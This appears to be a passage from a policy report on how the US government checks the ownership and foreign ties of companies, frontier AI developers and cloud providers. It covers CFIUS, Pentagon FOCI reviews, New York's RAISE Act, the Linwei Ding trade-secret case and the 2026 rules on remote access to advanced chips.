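Bramwell (2026) reports in *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief for "millions of law-abiding business owners" that would not compromise national security. The burden argument has some force, since nearly all of the 32 million businesses were presumably ordinary, and each had to file so that investigators could find a few that weren't. The security argument is weaker because a person who wants to hide foreign ownership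 has good reason to use an American company, and American companies are now exempt from reporting.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in late October 2026 to restore the reporting requirement. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) argues that the law helps police and prosecutors catch money launderers. The states say FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and they have asked the court to stop the agency from deleting its data. The law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemptions remain in force during the case and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data. If it has, a victory for the states could restore the reporting requirement but not necessarily the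 old records.

### Do the firms that sell companies check their customers?

Governments also rely on private intermediaries to identify owners. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients are supposed to identify those clients. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms do so in a field experiment, *Global Shell Games*, first published in 2012 and expanded into a book in 2014.

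The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Some emails came from apparently low-risk customers in countries with little corruption. Others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the identification rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording of the email.

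In 48 percent of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport. This includes 22 percent in which the provider asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in wealthy countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make providers more likely to follow them, but an offer of extra money made them less likely to demand certified documents. Providers were less willing to answer customers with an apparent link to terrorism, so some did notice an obvious danger.

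These percentages are shares of replies, not of all the firms approached. Some providers may have ignored an email because they distrusted it, and others might have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and several countries have tightened their rules since. Even so, a dishonest customer needs only one careless provider. If 22 percent of the providers who reply ask for no documents, and a customer hears from five of them at random, the chance that at least one will ask for none is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71 percent. Customers' ability to shop around therefore limits how much raising the average standard helps.

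Also, a passport identifies only the person who ordered the company, and that person may be an employee, a lawyer or a nominee. A provider could examine every document properly and still not know who will own or direct the company a month later.

### Hidden owners among defense contractors

A buyer that doesn't know who is behind a supplier can be defrauded. GAO's 2019 review covered 32 cases of ownership-related fraud against the Pentagon that ended in a court decision or settlement between 2012 and 2018. In some, one owner ran several companies that pretended to compete, which pushed up prices. In others, companies misrepresented who owned or controlled them to get contracts reserved for certain groups, such as disabled veterans.

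In one case, a foreign manufacturer that was not eligible for the contracts worked through a US-based company. It illegally exported sensitive military data and supplied defective parts, and the Pentagon had to ground at least 47 fighter aircraft. Checking the supplier's address or place of registration would not have revealed the foreign manufacturer, because the supplier was American on paper.

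GAO warns that the 32 cases it reviewed may not be representative of undiscovered fraud. Investigators or courts already knew about all of them, so the cleverest schemes are probably missing. The review shows how people conceal ownership, but the cases cannot be used to reliably estimate how many of the roughly 38,000 contractors awarded new Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2018 had hidden owners.

GAO also looked for less obvious connections by analyzing bids on about 2,700 government solicitations from fiscal 2015 to 2017. It searched for supposedly separate bidders that had details in common. In one example, the bidders shared addresses and a management team. This method can expose a link without ownership documents, using data the government already has. It can't prove common ownership, since unrelated companies may use the same office building or accountant. The Pentagon considered the detailed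 results sensitive, so the public version of the review doesn't show how many suspicious pairs GAO found.

Since November 2014, companies that want federal contracts have had to name their immediate owner and their highest-level owner when they register. But both entries are for legal entities, and the rules did not require bidders to name the people behind them. For example, a contractor might belong to a Delaware company, which belongs to a Singapore holding company, which belongs to one person in Shanghai. The contractor would report both companies but could leave out the person. GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess the risks of contractor ownership across the department, and the Pentagon agreed.

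## Who checks the foreign ties of frontier AI developers?

SBIR applicants answer questions about their owners, lenders, staff and foreign partners on a single form. Frontier AI developers have no general duty to disclose this information. Instead, they face several narrower checks, each triggered by a particular event, such as a foreign investment, a defense contract or a sale of shares to the public. From January 2027, New York will also require the largest developers to name their main owners. Most of these checks focus on investors and reveal little about the engineers who know how the models work.

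### Foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can attach conditions to a foreign investment that raises security concerns, and the president can block the deal.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Its rules set no percentage for control and ask instead whether the investor could decide important matters, such as the sale of the company's main assets. Since a 2018 law, CFIUS can also review smaller investments in certain sensitive businesses, including companies that develop export-controlled technology or hold sensitive data on more than a million people. Frontier developers may well meet one of these descriptions. Even then, a small investment falls under CFIUS only if the investor gets at least one of these:

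- access to technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate a director or the right to observe meetings
- a role, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the sensitive technology or data

Suppose one foreign fund buys 8 percent of a developer and gets only a share of the profits, while another buys 1 percent and sends an observer to board meetings. CFIUS can review the second investment but generally not the first. This distinction makes sense if the government mainly wants to protect technology, because the observer may hear about a new model long before its release. An ownership threshold of 5 percent would cover only the first fund.

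Investors don't have to report most deals to CFIUS. They must report a deal if sending the company's technology to the investor would require an export license. They must also report it if a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of an investor that is buying at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business. A state fund that buys 10 percent of a developer and gets a board observer may have no duty to report the deal, unless the export license rule applies. CFIUS can still review an unreported deal after it closes if it learns of the deal.

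The law keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so a developer's customers usually can't tell whether anyone has examined its investors. CFIUS also reviews only transactions, so a developer can hire an engineer with a second job abroad or come to depend on a foreign customer without triggering a review.

### Foreign money in the leading developers

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, one of the largest known foreign stakes in an American frontier developer. Funds owned or backed by Gulf governments have also invested in these developers. MGX, from Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in xAI and Anthropic. Allocations, a company that administers investment funds, lists GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, among Anthropic's backers.

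Announcements of these investments usually name the fund, which shows that a foreign government has a financial interest in the developer. They usually don't disclose the size of the stake or whether the government can vote, attend board meetings or see technical information.

One better-documented case is the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX's 2024 sale of its shares in Anthropic. A company belonging to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million worth. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, even though the shares carried no voting rights.

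An investor without votes may still gain influence if the company hopes for more money from it. In a 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for taking purely financial investment from the Gulf but acknowledged that the prospect of later investments could give the funds some soft power. Ownership records would not show this influence, which would be strongest when a developer was short of money.

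Chinese investors have bought into at least one leading American technology company through special purpose vehicles (SPVs). In 2021 a subsidiary of Leo Group, a Chinese listed company, agreed to put about $50 million into an American-run fund that was buying shares in SpaceX. The plan became public because Leo Group announced it to its shareholders. SpaceX objected, the fund returned the money, and the subsidiary sued in Delaware. According to a 2025 ProPublica report, a SpaceX investor testified in that case that the company accepted Chinese money if it came through offshore vehicles.

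When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, anyone who already held SpaceX shares through a special purpose vehicle (SPV) became an indirect part-owner of a frontier AI developer without making a new investment. Such small, indirect stakes normally give investors no say in the company, so they matter mainly if the investor also receives technical information.

### Defense contracts

The Pentagon asks about a wider range of ties when it assesses foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes this assessment only when a contractor needs access to classified information, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The agency uses a standard questionnaire to ask about foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more, foreign directors, debts to foreign lenders and income from foreign customers. It also asks whether nominees or brokers hold 10 percent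 or more of the voting shares for other people. If the agency finds a problem, it can require changes, such as handing a foreign owner's votes to American trustees.

A developer might never face these questions even if the military uses its model on a classified network. A cleared contractor could run the model there. If the developer's staff had no access to classified information, the developer might not need a clearance or a FOCI review.

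In December 2019, Congress told the Pentagon to extend its checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, under section 847 of that year's defense authorization act. The Pentagon published a proposed rule more than six years later, on May 7, 2026. Contractors and subcontractors would have to disclose their beneficial owners and any FOCI before they receive an award, a contract change or an extension, according to the law firm Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026). They would also have to make any changes needed to reduce the risk.

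The comment period closed on July 6, according to the summary in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2026). The Pentagon had not issued a final rule when the law firm Ward & Berry advised contractors to prepare for one (*Expanded FOCI Oversight Is Coming*).

The most important part of the proposal for AI developers is its exception for commercial products and services, which generally applies unless the Pentagon decides that a particular purchase should be covered. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026) stresses that this is not a blanket exemption. Still, a developer that sells the Pentagon the same AI model it sells to banks might disclose nothing, while a small company building a $6 million custom sensor would have to name its owners. Contract lawyers and industry groups have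 complained that the exception is unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*.

The Pentagon also buys AI through agreements called "other transactions," which its ordinary contracting rules don't govern. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was one of these. A change to the ordinary rules would not automatically apply to future agreements of this kind.

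If the rule takes effect, the agency that does the checks will need many more staff or much quicker methods. Its annual FOCI caseload would rise from about 2,000 to 41,000, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026). The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses (quoted by the law firm Venable, 2026). A frontier developer with hundreds of investors would compete with thousands of parts suppliers for reviewers' time.

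### Bans on buying from Chinese companies

Section 805 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 bars the Pentagon outright from buying from companies on its list of Chinese military companies, or from companies they control. The ban on direct contracts began on June 30, 2026, and a ban on buying their goods and services through other suppliers follows a year later. *Pentagon Launches Section 805 Website for Defense Industry Guidance* (Edwards, 2026) describes a new website that explains the restrictions and how contractors can apply for a waiver.

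Section 805 can apply to AI developers, although it was not written for AI. The Pentagon added Tencent, a Chinese internet company that develops AI models, to the list in January 2025. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress named another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and told the Pentagon to keep that company's AI off its systems.

These bans are easy to apply to a company that sells under its own name, but harder to apply to models that anyone can download. An American contractor could adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon. If all the contractor's shareholders were American, a search of ownership records would find no foreign ties. The Pentagon would have to ask which model the contractor started with and find a way to check the answer.

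The bans also don't cover an American developer with a Chinese minority investor, since it is neither on the list nor controlled by a listed company. A shared lobbyist is a much weaker tie than a shareholder, yet a newer law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that hire lobbyists who also work for Chinese military companies, according to Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors*.

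### What Anthropic's share offering revealed

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish information about who owns and controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, describes five kinds of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
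| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally none | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's filing projects that Amazon will own 14.7 percent of the company's stock after the offering and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Together they would have about 28.4 percent of the economic interest but no ordinary votes. The founders' company would have most of the votes on general matters, though its Class F share carries no claim on the profits. A reviewer who measured control by economic stakes would start with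 Amazon and Google and could overlook the founders.

This structure protects Anthropic well against a hostile shareholder. A foreign investor who bought every Class A share still couldn't outvote the founders on general matters or choose the trust's directors. But the structure also concentrates power in a few people. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' help. Any foreign ties of the founders and trustees therefore matter more than those of an ordinary investor.

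Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's cloud partners, which could give them influence that the ownership figures don't show. A foreign partner in the same position would also appear only as a non-voting owner.

The filing also shows ownership at only one point in time. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so such a buyer of part of Amazon's stake would get votes that Amazon never had.

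In a share offering, a company typically discloses only its directors, senior officers and holders of more than 5 percent of its shares. If the company is worth $500 billion, a foreign fund could own $24 billion in shares and stay below that threshold. The threshold works reasonably well for identifying investors who might influence a vote, but it can easily miss a foreign government's investment of billions of dollars.

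### Ownership rules in state AI laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to report their owners, investors or foreign ties.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to name owners. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law. California's law has no equivalent to the ownership provision, however.

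From January 1, 2027, these companies must file a statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns "a five percent or greater interest" or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent.

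The higher threshold removes most of the information. Anthropic would have to name Amazon and Google if it filed while still private, but not once its shares trade publicly. The founders' company is a harder case because it is unclear under the provision whether 50.1 percent of the votes, with no claim on profits, counts as a 50 percent "interest".

The New York provision doesn't require developers to disclose their owners' nationality or any other foreign tie. Developers may list "persons or entities," so a special purpose vehicle could appear under its own name with no mention of the people behind it. The state office decides what information the statement must contain and could add questions about foreign ties and the people behind listed entities. If it doesn't, someone will still have to investigate the listed owners to find this information.

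The provision also doesn't require the office to check the names against other records. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, owes a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Other penalties may apply, but this one alone would not deter a developer with a strong reason to hide an investor. Developers must update the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred.

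The federal register of beneficial owners doesn't fill the gap, since American companies such as Anthropic are now exempt.

The table shows how three of the checks apply to four hypothetical ties. In all four, the developer is a sensitive business under the CFIUS rules, and any investors have only the rights listed.

| Foreign tie | Can CFIUS review it? | Would New York's list name the holder while the developer is private? | Would shareholder disclosure name the holder after a public listing? |
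|---|---|---|---|
| A state fund owns 6 percent in nonvoting shares | Generally no | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A fund owns 2 percent and sends an observer to board meetings | Yes | No | Generally no |
| An investor owns 1 percent through an SPV that someone else manages | Generally no | No | No |
| An engineer secretly runs a company in China | No | No | No |

### An engineer with a second company

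The last row describes the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and began copying confidential files three years later. At the time, an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit Ding, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The company, Rongshu, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 Ding founded another company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to train large AI models.

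The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train its own large models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account in about a year, and that a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding avoided detection by pasting the material into a notes application on a company laptop and converting the notes to PDF files before uploading them, and that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China.

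Vetting Ding in 2019 would not have revealed either company, because his known dealings with them began years later. The useful ownership record was Zhisuan's, not Google's. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program, gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). But Google did no business with Zhisuan, so it had no ordinary reason to look up the company's founder. Google could have found the connection by regularly searching for companies run by its employees, or noticed the theft by monitoring what employees uploaded.

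In late 2023 Ding also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government. In his application he promised to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer that December, less than two weeks before resigning from Google.

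A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, described the theft as benefiting the People's Republic of China. In August the judge let the trade-secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

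On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, and Ding is challenging the remaining convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

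In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. This is consistent with the judge's ruling because the sanctions law applies to foreign companies that take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, and the government doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to help the Chinese state. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

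The case is good evidence that an engineer can take valuable information from a frontier developer without any change in the developer's ownership, but weaker evidence of what talent programs do. Ding's application shows that he wanted the program's support, but the judge found that the evidence as a whole did not prove that he intended to benefit the government. That intention matters a great deal when someone is accused of spying, but it makes little practical difference to Google, which lost control of the files either way.

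### A Chinese startup that moved to Singapore

A company can also change its legal home while its founders remain within another government's reach. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. It was not a frontier developer, because it built its product largely on other companies' models. It started in China and moved to Singapore in July 2025. That December, the American company Meta bought it for about $2 billion.

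Chinese officials began looking into the sale almost at once. The commerce ministry announced on January 8, 2026, that it and other departments would assess the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, opened a security review. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* cites possible data transfers and foreign ownership of services operating in China as the reasons for the review. In March, China barred Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

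On April 27 the commission ordered the companies to undo the sale, four months after Meta completed it. In a one-line statement, the commission said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

Before Meta's purchase of Manus, the American venture capital firm Benchmark had invested in the company in 2025, and Senator John Cornyn questioned whether American money should go to a company with Chinese roots, according to the news site NeuronFeed. The Treasury reportedly also asked about the investment, under a new rule that restricts American funding of Chinese AI companies. CFIUS was not the obvious body to review Meta's purchase, because it examines foreign investors in American businesses, and Meta is an American company buying a foreign one.

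A reviewer who checked only where Manus was registered would have called it Singaporean, and one who checked only its owner after the sale would have called it American. Meta would not have learned from either check that the Chinese government could stop the founders at the border and demand that the deal be reversed.

This shows that a government can have power over a company in which it owns no shares. It doesn't show that Manus worked for the Chinese government, which was blocking what the company wanted to do. To find ties other than ownership, a reviewer has to ask where the key people live and travel, where the company still has staff and data, and which governments claim authority over its technology. Founders' nationality is a poor substitute for those answers, since two founders with Chinese passports may have very different connections to China.

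## What must cloud providers know about their customers?

No US law requires every cloud provider to identify its customers and their owners. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, but it never took effect. A narrower rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers data centers abroad that use advanced American chips. Their operators must find out whether they are supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. American providers must also turn away customers whom the Treasury has blocked under its sanctions, wherever the chips are.

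| Measure | What it says about cloud customers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Commerce should write customer-identification rules | Instructs Commerce, not providers |
| Commerce proposal (January 2024) | US providers and their foreign resellers would identify foreign customers and report large AI training runs | Never took effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Training certain models for some foreign customers is a warning sign | Never enforced, now rescinded |
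| Commerce guidance (May 2025) | Chip sellers should look for listed warning signs and check data centers | Advice, though ignoring it is risky |
| Chip license policy (January 2026) | Chinese buyers of certain chips must screen remote users | Binding on companies that seek licenses on these terms |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Supplying large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies requires a license | Binding |
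| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls would cover remote access itself | Passed by the House, not yet law |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Providers could report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in Congress |

### Why renting differs from exporting

When an American company ships chips to Malaysia, they cross a border and someone else takes possession of them, but a company in Beijing can rent the same chips without moving them. The customer sends data and instructions over the internet and downloads the result, which may be a trained AI model.

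The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in another country. Representative Josh Gottheimer described this as "simply renting what they can't buy," as quoted in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

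There is a case for treating chip sales and cloud rentals differently. A buyer can keep a chip for years, resell it or use it for anything, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a rented chip within minutes and has billing records of how much the customer used. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that control over digital access can be more precise than control over chip sales, because a government can limit the amount of computing power and suspend access at any time.

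That advantage depends on the provider knowing who the customer is. An exporter can investigate a buyer before shipping anything, but a cloud customer can open an account, pass the login to another company and resell spare capacity within two days, without moving any hardware. A single check when the account opens would miss this, much as a check before an SBIR award misses an investor who joins a year later.

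### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

Rules on cloud customers were first aimed at hacking rather than AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers. The order covers "infrastructure as a service," which means renting out servers where customers run their own software and store data. According to the law firm Steptoe, it told the Commerce Department to require American providers to identify foreign customers and keep records. It also told Commerce to work with other agencies on restrictions, called "special measures," against foreign people and places involved in such hacking.

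Commerce took three years to publish a full proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). By then President Biden had also issued an order on AI. The proposal carried out parts of both orders, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains, so a rule against hackers also required reporting the training of large AI models.

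Ostrell Freight, an invented company in Singapore, shows how the proposal would have worked. The company plans delivery routes and wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips from an American provider for three months. The founder owns 40 percent of Ostrell, a Hong Kong holding company owns 35 percent, and employees own the rest.

Ostrell gives the provider its name, main business address, country of incorporation, email addresses, telephone numbers and source of payment. The provider also records the IP addresses from which Ostrell uses the account. Ostrell must name its beneficial owners, whom the proposal defined as individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The founder qualifies. The holding company is not an individual, so Ostrell has to identify the people who own it. If one person owns all of it, that person has an indirect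 stake of 35 percent in Ostrell and must be named. If two siblings own it equally, multiplying the stakes gives each 17.5 percent, and Ostrell could leave both out unless one of them has substantial control.

**What the provider verifies.** Each provider would write its own customer identification program, suited to the risks of its business. It could ask for documents, such as Ostrell's registration certificate and the founder's passport, or compare Ostrell's answers with a commercial database. These checks can establish that Ostrell exists and that the founder is a real person, but they are much weaker evidence that the list of owners is complete. To check the list, the provider would need the shareholder records of both Ostrell and the Hong Kong company, and even those could name a nominee instead of the real owner. The provider would also have to set out in its program what it will do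 if verification fails, including when it will refuse or close an account.

An American customer would be exempt from these checks only if all its beneficial owners were also American. A Delaware company with a foreign owner would therefore have to go through them, although it no longer has to report that owner to the Treasury's register. The provider would still learn about the foreign owner mainly from the customer.

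Ostrell would have to tell the provider about any new beneficial owner. The provider would periodically confirm that its information was still correct and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Like the SBIR rules on reporting changes, these requirements work best with honest customers, because a company that hid an owner at the start has no reason to report the next one.

**Resellers.** Ostrell might instead rent the chips through a Malaysian company that resells the American provider's services. The reseller would then need its own identification program and would collect the same information. The American provider would have to make sure the program existed, give Commerce a copy on request and end the relationship if the reseller did not run it properly. This would close an obvious way around the rule, but it would make an American company responsible for checks it doesn't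 carry out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* also notes that Commerce could have used special measures to prohibit or restrict accounts for particular customers or whole foreign jurisdictions.

The provider would have had to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have covered the amount of computation, the dates and the customer's security practices. Commerce was to define which models counted. Biden's order used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the same number that New York's RAISE Act uses. Ostrell would fall far short of it. Each of its 1,000 H200 chips can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in AI training. If the chips ran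 at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the threshold.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. Executive Order 13984 did not depend on that order, so Commerce could still return to the customer checks. It is unclear whether Commerce intends to do so.

### The diffusion rule and the 2025 warning signs

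In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to most countries and added controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers that a model learns in training. It also added an item to Commerce's list of "red flags," warning signs that a company should investigate before proceeding: a request for computing services to help train a controlled model for a company headquartered in certain countries, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. The rule did not require cloud providers to identify all their customers.

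The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Some older requirements never lapsed. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its office in another country. Commerce had to issue a reminder of this requirement on May 31, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

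When Commerce dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it published guidance for companies that sell chips or equipment containing them. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the warning signs include a customer whose address is a home, a mail center or a virtual office, and one with no apparent business reason or infrastructure for training AI. Another is a customer whose purchases of advanced chips have risen sharply since the United States restricted them in 2022. The recommended checks include finding out when the customer was founded, asking what it will do with the chips and getting a written statement from the data center. Crowell & Moring notes that Commerce expects sellers to run these checks on all new customers and when they evaluate a cloud provider.

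The guidance singles out data centers that can power more than 10 megawatts of equipment containing advanced chips. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these "merit additional scrutiny" because they could train AI models for companies from countries of concern. Electricity use is a helpful measure because a power connection is harder to fake than a shareholder. But it shows only what a data center can do, so it can't be used to tell honest operators from dishonest ones.

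None of this created a general duty to identify cloud customers, but it affected what a company could later claim not to have known. Many export rules apply only when a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which under the regulations includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider that trains a model for a Chinese customer may need a license if it knows the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a provider that ignored several warning signs would have trouble claiming ignorance.

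### Customer checks as a condition of chip sales

In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China, including the Nvidia H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review each application case by case instead of presuming denial. In return, the exporter must meet several conditions, two of which concern the buyer's own customers.

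The exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must describe those procedures. The exporter must also list any remote users that are located in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Macau or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places.

This is the most explicit KYC requirement in the US chip rules, but it oddly relies on the buyer to do the screening. Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 5,000 H200s and rents them to 60 businesses. The American exporter promises that the Chinese company will screen those businesses for users the US government wants to exclude, such as military suppliers. The Chinese company may have little wish to do so, and its own government may press it not to. Commerce says it will routinely confirm the relevant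 parts of exporters' certifications, but American officials would struggle to monitor who logs in to a data center in China. The list of users also becomes outdated when the company takes on a new customer.

The conditions still have some value. Officials can compare the names on a written list with intelligence, and if the list is false, they have a reason to refuse the next license. Commerce expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to read each list closely.

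### The November 2026 rule

Commerce then dealt with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and uses the term "super intelligence," the administration's official name for AI. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

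The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than treating their rental as an export. A company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, which here includes Hong Kong. If a data center starts serving such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to get the license.

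"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H200 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. This is a low limit for frontier AI, since 760 of these chips running at 40 percent of full speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers even customers who could train useful models but nothing close to the largest ones.

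Operators must conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers and look for anyone in the listed countries who owns part of a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This goes further than the 2024 proposal's 25 percent threshold. But the license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, which a minority stake does not determine.

If Ostrell rented its 1,000 H200s from a data center in Malaysia, the rental would total about 15.8 million units, which is over the limit. The operator would have to ask about the Hong Kong holding company, which owns 35 percent of Ostrell. But that stake alone probably would not make the holding company Ostrell's parent, so Ostrell would count as Singaporean and the operator would not need a license to serve it. If the holding company bought another 20 percent, it would own a majority, and the operator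 would probably need a license. A test based on headquarters is also hard to apply to companies that move, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore.

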